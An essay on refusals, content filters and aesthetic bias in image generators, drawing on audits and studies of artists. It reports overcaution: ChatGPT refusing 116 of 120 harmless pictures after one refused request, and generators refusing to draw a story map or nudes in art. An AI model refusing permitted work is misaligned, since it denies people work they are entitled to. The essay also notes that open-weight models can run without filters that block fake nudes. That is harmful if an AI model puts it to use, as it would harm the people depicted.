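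For many of the refused subjects, a generated picture is less intrusive than a photograph because it doesn't expose a real person. A search for syphilis or childbirth may turn up photographs of real patients, who may not have expected strangers to look at them.

Providers could offer adults an optional filter, like SafeSearch, for subjects such as breastfeeding, acne and classical nudes, where the only person who might be upset is the user who asked for the image. They could keep fixed limits on fake nudes and forged ballots, because an optional filter doesn't protect the victim or the voters when someone else controls the setting. Providers would still need some way to keep children from changing it.

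### When the picture itself would stereotype

Some of these refusals may prevent insulting images. Riccio and colleagues acknowledge that a portrait of "a person with mental health issues" implies that such people look a certain way. The same is true of debt, polyamory and many illnesses, which don't show in a face. The model has to invent a visible sign, such as messy hair or a desperate stare, and the result could add to the stigma that the audit was meant to criticise.

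This objection is weak for visible conditions such as obesity, severe acne and breastfeeding, because an accurate picture of them need not be a caricature. If the model can draw only a caricature, refusing may be kinder in the short term, but the people concerned then no longer appear in the product's pictures. The objection is strong for invisible conditions, though a generator could ask what the user wants to show, for instance a person in a therapist's office.

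For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned recorded stereotypes into 1,831 scenes and requested each scene three times, with wording meant to leave the stereotyped detail open. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned a picture 99.7% of the time, and its pictures had the highest average stereotype score of four models, 3.49 out of 5. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned nothing for 21.2% of the requests, including 44.0% of those about race and 29.9% of those about religion. The pictures it did return scored 3.16, close to the 3.22 of Stable Diffusion 3, which returned a picture for every request. The comparison is rough because the scores for Nano Banana 2 cover a different mix of prompts, but refusing some requests doesn't seem to have made its remaining pictures much less stereotyped.

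### What newer products refuse

OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models tested in OVERT and the audit, and *IMPLICIT-Bench* only partly updates those results. Dai and colleagues chose scenes that tend to produce stereotypes, and some of the prompts are barely requests for a picture. Nano Banana 2 failed three times out of three on "Brahmin people in a general social perception", which an illustrator might also decline. It also failed all three times on a bartender "being described" after taking an order. In its chat interface it answered some prompts with text, so it may have misread them as requests for a description. Even so, the gap between 21.2% and 0.3% shows that two leading companies still treat the same harmless requests very differently.

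GPT Image 2 wrongly refused to draw an "escape from the mental hospital map" for *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories. Some requests refused by the tested models succeeded on a second attempt, and others succeeded after the testers added that the content was fictitious.

A low refusal rate can also mean that harmful requests get through. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tested eleven generators with requests for pictures that don't look shocking but could serve a harmful purpose. The generators refused 2.45% on average, and GPT Image 2, the strictest, refused 5.38%. A product can refuse to draw a map for a story and still accept nearly all requests of a more dangerous kind if its filters react mainly to alarming words and images.

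Counting refusals has also become harder. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) found that the interface for Google's Nano Banana had no error code for filtered content, so the researchers treated the code "unknown" as a sign of moderation after checking by hand that it appeared for prompts other models had refused.

Image generators can also refuse harmless requests after refusing an earlier one in the same conversation, which tests that send one prompt at a time can miss. For *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) opened 30 conversations with ChatGPT in November 2025 by uploading a watermarked photograph of a room and asking for the text to be removed. ChatGPT refused, as its rules require. It also refused to make a clean recreation of the room, which it had sometimes offered as an alternative in earlier trials. DeVilling then requested four unrelated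 pictures, of a modern kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup, and ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 requests. When DeVilling made the same four requests in ten new conversations, ChatGPT accepted all 40.

A request for a coffee cup has nothing to do with a watermark, although a provider might reasonably watch a user more closely after an attempt to break the rules. Requests for computer code still worked in the same conversations, so the block applied only to pictures. It showed no sign of fading during the longest session, which lasted nine minutes. In 13 of the 30 conversations, ChatGPT gave the earlier requests as the reason for the refusals, and in four cases it suggested starting a new chat. That advice was sound, but a user who didn't get it could easily have concluded that ChatGPT never draws ordinary subjects such as kitchens. The test covers one product on one day,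 and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since.

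## What artists lose and how they adapt

When a generator refuses a prompt, the artist loses one picture and may still get it by trying again or using another product. Artists who work with image generators for longer also describe a more gradual loss, in which the pictures they get are cleaner, happier and more conventional than the ones they wanted. No usage policy requires this, and an audit that counts refusals won't detect it.

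### Thirteen queer artists and DALL·E 3

*Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025) studied 13 queer artists in the United States who had unlimited access to DALL·E 3 and GPT-4 for five weeks in 2024. They included poets, painters, sculptors, textile artists and a performance artist. The group met online every week. Before three of the meetings, the artists made slides, such as a letter to an artist whose work had helped build the models. The researchers also logged the prompts, so they could compare what the artists said with what they had tried.

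DALL·E 3 refused 401 of their 2,092 requests, or 19%. Several artists had requests refused over bodies and sex. One wanted a female sphinx in the manner of the 19th-century painter Gustave Moreau, and apologised to Moreau in a letter because the makers of these tools "don't want to be seen as smut-peddlers". A maker of homoerotic art asked, "How is a queer perspective Not Safe For Work?" Pictures critical of the police, including scenes of arrests at protests, were also hard to get.

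The team fitted a statistical model to the prompts to see which words were associated with refusals. "Female" was among the 40 words most associated with refusal, and "male" was among the 40 most associated with acceptance. This fits one artist's impression that scenes with women were refused more often, but the evidence is weak. One person wrote 713 of the prompts, about a third, and many were repeats, so a few requests retried many times could have put a word on the list. The team also thought the filter favored some artistic styles, because prompts with "Studio Ghibli" tended to succeed while those naming the horror artist Junji Ito tended to fail. OpenAI's rule on living artists is a simpler explanation, since it covers Ito but not a studio.

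Artists also complained about the style of the images the generator did produce. When one asked for a tornado, DALL·E 3 added butterflies, which the artist took as an insistence on hope. Another asked for a poorly rendered catfish and got a finished-looking one with larger brush strokes. A third, who had made asymmetrical, glitchy pictures with Midjourney, spent seven rounds refining a prompt with GPT-4's help, but DALL·E 3 still returned tidy, balanced compositions. "I want something that's haunting," this artist said. A Native American artist wanted pottery like that of Juan Quezada, whose designs are highly asymmetrical, but the model kept filling the empty space with repeated patterns. Taylor and colleagues call the cheerful side of this tendency "hyper-positivity".

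Some of the artists found the same tendencies useful. A textile and installation artist who doesn't draw well used DALL·E 3 to sketch ideas for clients, and a crochet artist used it to make reference pictures of minotaurs and fungi. The maker of homoerotic art eventually stopped fighting the tools, used them to build a pitch for an imaginary queer start-up, and concluded that they were "really good at work".

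The study is good evidence of what frustrated these 13 people, but it can't show how common the frustration is. Most of them seemed more interested in testing or breaking the models than in using them for their art. They also used DALL·E 3 through a Microsoft service, so Microsoft's filters may have caused some of the refusals. The team left the style setting at its default, "vivid", which may partly explain the images' glossy look.

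### Ten artists and Stable Diffusion 3

Two years later, de Groote and Riccio observed ten artists of seven nationalities using Stable Diffusion 3 on a free website (*Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*). Each artist first described a picture they expected the model to stereotype or censor, and how it should look. They then generated up to ten pictures while thinking aloud, and gave an interview afterwards.

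Neutral prompts produced people who seemed to be posing for an advertisement. An artist who asked for a female AI researcher got a polished young white woman and felt that the model "prioritized beauty over reality". A designer who asked for a café owner got one with a pretty smile, and pointed out that café owners are often tired. A New Zealand artist asked for a Maori woman and got one with bare shoulders and very little clothing. Two gay men kissing were shown nude, while a straight couple were clothed. An Argentinian artist wanted an image of a gay man who was neither muscular nor half-naked. Asking for other body types led to more nudity, and adding "fully clothed" did not help until the artist placed the man in the mountains.

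Correcting one stereotype sometimes produced another. When the AI researcher in the image was changed to a Japanese person, the scene outside the office became dark, which reminded the artist of the cliché about Japanese overwork. The designer asked for images of a tired woman serving espresso and varied only the woman's description. In the results, blonde women often smiled and posed, while Gambian and Latin American women looked serious and focused on their work.

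The evidence for self-censorship comes from a single participant, a Pakistani film-maker who wanted to show a religious figure respectfully. He feared the result would be a caricature, so he gave up part of his idea before any filter or model had blocked it. He avoided the word "prophet" and described a silhouette on a dune with a camel. In one result, the person was holding the camel's head, which the film-maker thought believers could take as an offensive reference to the battle of Karbala.

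These artists chose subjects they expected to go wrong, and each saw only a few pictures. The study therefore shows what such failures look like and how much work they cause, but not how often they occur. A few results were better than expected. One participant, for example, had not thought the model would show gay men kissing at all.

### Which losses come from filters

Despite the word "censorship" in its title, the Stable Diffusion 3 study describes no request that a filter blocked. The workshop study contains both refusals and failures of the model, and the remedies differ:

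| What the artists met | Product | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of erotic pictures and criticism of the police | DALL·E 3 | Filters on prompts or finished pictures |
| Refusals of Junji Ito's style | DALL·E 3 | Rule on living artists |
| Butterflies around a tornado | DALL·E 3 | Prompt rewriting or the model's training |
| Symmetry and polish | DALL·E 3 | The model's training, perhaps the "vivid" setting |
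| Repeated patterns on Quezada's pottery | DALL·E 3 | Too few training pictures |
| White professionals, undressed gay men and Maori women | Stable Diffusion 3 | Training data |
| Avoiding the word "prophet" | Stable Diffusion 3 | The artist's own caution |

A looser content policy would let the artists make more erotic pictures and protest scenes, but the model would probably still put butterflies in the tornado. Stricter filtering could worsen the problem with the undressed gay men. Stability AI had already removed explicit pictures from the training data, and the model still drew bare skin. An output filter would block many of those pictures, so users would get fewer pictures of gay men.

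People with unfashionable features may face a similar problem. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, generated 5,984 pictures with two image models, one of them trained only on pictures labelled safe for work. Women and non-binary social media users then rated 1,200 of the generated pictures. About 22% of those contained explicit content. Prompts with traits the team classed as negative, such as "a wide nose", led to higher NSFW ratings whatever the person's gender. Even an accurate filter would then block pictures of people with wide noses more often than pictures of others.

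### Training pictures chosen for beauty

Some of the polish probably begins with the choice of training data. Developers who drop unattractive pictures often score them with the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which gives ratings from 1 to 10. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on a collection selected this way. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, ran the predictor on about 330,000 pictures of art from the Metropolitan Museum and the online encyclopedia WikiArt. These are some of the WikiArt results:

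| | Pictures | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 5.97 | 539 |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 5.90 | 693 |
| Nudes | 1,923 | 5.45 | 3 |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 |
| Edouard Cortès, who painted city streets | 214 | 7.09 | 208 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 5.51 | 1 |

Researchers commonly treat a score of 6.5 as the mark of a high-quality picture. MONET uses a lower cut-off of 5, but if that refers to the same version of the predictor, more than half of these abstract paintings would still have failed it.

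In LAION's collection, captions that mention women appeared more often than chance among the top-scoring pictures, and captions that mention LGBTQ+ people appeared less often. At the Metropolitan Museum, the predictor gave no African, Islamic or Egyptian work a score of 6.5 or higher. The museum result is harder to interpret because many of those works are objects, and the predictor also gave low scores to nearly all European sculpture and decorative art.

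LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone and chose between versions by eye. The ratings behind it came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Schuhmann seems to have regarded it as a rough start and invited others to improve it. Training used each picture's average rating, so a daring photograph that divides people can get the same score as a dull one.

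### Training models to please people

Preference training can narrow the range further. Developers often tune a generator to score well with a reward model, software that predicts which pictures people would prefer. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested what happens when a user wants something that most people would dislike. They took 300 captions of everyday photographs and had a language model add deliberate flaws or unpleasant moods, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or fear. Each generator made a picture from each version, and the same language model judged which picture fitted the altered prompt better. Its judgements agreed closely with human ones. For DanceFlux, a version of the open-weight model Flux Dev with extra preference training, the picture made from the altered prompt fitted that prompt no better than the picture made from the plain caption about 64%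 of the time.

A simpler test used faces. The team wrote 30 prompts in which only the emotion changed, and software scored how well each face showed it:

| | Happy | Sad | Angry | Fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DanceFlux | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Flux Krea | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Nano Banana | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

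DanceFlux is Flux Dev with extra training, so the gap between the two is the best evidence that this training caused the loss. Its happy faces improved, but its score for anger fell by almost half, though thirty prompts per emotion is a small sample. The loss isn't inevitable. Guo and colleagues found no significant drop in how often Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium followed the altered prompts after developers tuned it with a different reward model. Flux Krea, which a small team tuned to its own taste, beat Flux Dev on three of the four emotions. Google's Nano Banana did best on sadness and fear.

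The reward models explain much of this. HPSv3, a recent one, picked the picture that fitted the altered prompt only 38% of the time, when chance would give 50%. CLIP, which has no preference training, picked it 91% of the time. HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 points, while polished AI pictures can reach 10 to 15. Guo and colleagues argue that people who use such generators adapt to an average taste, which they call "reversed alignment". They measured the models and not the users, so their claim about users is a hypothesis.

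Beauty also affects how people judge image quality. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank faces that were supposedly all AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Even when the instructions mentioned only image quality, people tended to rank the real faces they found attractive above the other real ones. Four of the five reward models tested showed the same bias.

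The team then used one of these reward models to steer generators given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". The average attractiveness score, rated by software from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 with one generator and from 0.49 to 0.69 with another. In a separate experiment, preference training made faces younger and more feminine. Someone illustrating a novel with a plain, middle-aged hero would have to work against these tendencies.

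Mannering and colleagues also found a simple correction. In one case, adjusting the scores for attractiveness cut the correlation between scores and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. They corrected only the scores, so it is not yet known whether a generator trained on the corrected scores would draw plainer faces.

### Artists who work with the naked body

Artists who depict nudity already face filters on social media. *Human aesthetics under the representational power of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 doctoral thesis by Riccio, who also led the 2024 audit of refusals, includes interviews with 14 artists who had lost work to moderation on platforms such as Instagram. One had to stop selling work through Instagram. Some institutions had turned artists down for residencies or prizes because they could not promote nudes online. One painter said, "It's like the media is inside my mind now."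 More than half of the 14 had given up part of their practice, for example by moving from photography to another medium or from full figures to portraits.

Riccio recruited people whom platforms had already censored, eight of them through the campaign group Don't Delete Art. The interviews therefore show how serious the consequences can be, but not how many artists suffer them.

The thesis also tests three public nudity classifiers on 143 artworks that platforms had removed. The classifiers flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of the works. The most lenient, the dating app Bumble's detector, which also helped to filter MONET, missed more than a quarter of the pornography in a comparison set. Results also varied widely by painter. Among 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, all three classifiers flagged 11 of the 53 by Zinaida Serebriakova (21%), compared with 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani and about 2%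 of all nudes by painters other than Serebriakova.

Riccio counts every flagged artwork as a mistake, though a school, for instance, might disagree. A method that compared each picture with phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Porn" accepted 84.7% of the removed artworks, more than any of the three classifiers. But it caught only 82.8% of the pornography, so a platform that adopted it would still have to choose between blocking more art and letting more pornography through.

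Although this part of the thesis concerns social media, image generators rely on similar classifiers, and in the 2024 audit they moderated most requests for artistic nudity to some degree. Even if an artist does get a nude from a generator, Instagram may remove it.

### Other products and open-weight models

An artist who wants a furious or frightened face could switch to Nano Banana, but its successor returned no image for about a fifth of the scenes in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, so a wider emotional range may come with more refusals. Artists who miss the strange, mushy pictures of early generators have fewer options. OpenAI ended website access to DALL·E 2 because, it said, DALL·E 3 has "higher quality images". Taylor and colleagues call that claim a matter of taste.

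People who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep that version even if the provider withdraws it, run it without the provider's filters, and train it further on their own pictures. This is the most complete way around refusals, including refusals to make fake nudes. It is less effective at recovering lost styles, because the effects of data selection and preference training are in the weights. Flux Krea's images look different partly because its developers started from a version of Flux without the usual tuning, which few artists could obtain or retrain.

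Who benefits also depends on hardware and skill. Older versions of Stable Diffusion run on a home computer with a good graphics card, while Sand AI's video model needs several high-end chips. Artists have to install and configure the software, and to restore a missing subject, they have to collect pictures and retrain the model. People who work on a phone or an old laptop depend on websites that run open models for them, and those sites have their own rules and payment companies, as CivitAI's users discovered. Neither of the two studies gave artists a model to run themselves, so it is unclear how many could do so.

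### Art about refusals

Some artists make the refusals their subject. In the workshop study, the maker of homoerotic art asked DALL·E 3 for "intimacy" 24 times. It refused five times, and the other 19 times it drew no same-sex couples. That is too few pictures to prove much. Even if one picture in ten showed a same-sex couple, a set of 19 would include none about 14% of the time. The artist laid the pictures over a photograph of two men kissing at a protest and left gaps for the refusals, which makes them visible in a way that an error message hardly does.

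Half of the artists in Riccio's thesis had responded to censorship through their work, for instance by inventing conspicuous ways to cover a body. "I use censorship to protest censorship itself," one said. Most of them added that good art made in response doesn't justify the removals.

Other protest art depends on what a generator's rules allow. The couple behind *The Rupublicans Project* used AI to depict anti-LGBTQ+ politicians in drag and raised money for queer causes. A ban on depicting public figures would stop this kind of satire, though the politicians might well regard the pictures as deepfakes.

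### Whether artists can use another medium

People can paint a sad face, photograph a nude or search for a picture of either without an image generator. This is a strong objection to calling the filters a serious loss for trained artists. Many of them also resent that companies trained these models on artists' work without permission, and would not miss the generators. The objection is also a reason to be careful with historical comparisons. In their audit of the aesthetics predictor, Taylor and colleagues recall the Nazi exhibition of "degenerate" modern art. But a low score from the predictor only keeps a picture out of a dataset, while the Nazi state confiscated art and banned artists from working.

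Switching to other media is harder for people who can't draw or can't afford a photographer. The textile artist in the workshop study needed sketches to sell work to clients. A search engine finds only pictures that already exist, so it is little help to someone who has imagined a particular tornado. Artists who do use other media can still have trouble reaching an audience. Platforms removed nudes by the painters and photographers in Riccio's thesis, even though the artists had made them without a text-to-image model.

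Most people who use image generators are not artists and are unlikely to switch to another medium, such as painting, when a picture comes out more cheerful than they wanted. People generate billions of pictures a week, so a default towards smooth, happy and attractive people could change what everyone is used to seeing. No one knows whether it also changes what people like, or what they make by other means. Some of Riccio's interviewees had the impression that younger artists already avoid nudity. The workshops lasted five weeks and the Stable Diffusion 3 sessions took a single sitting. Both were too short to show whether the artists' other work had changed.
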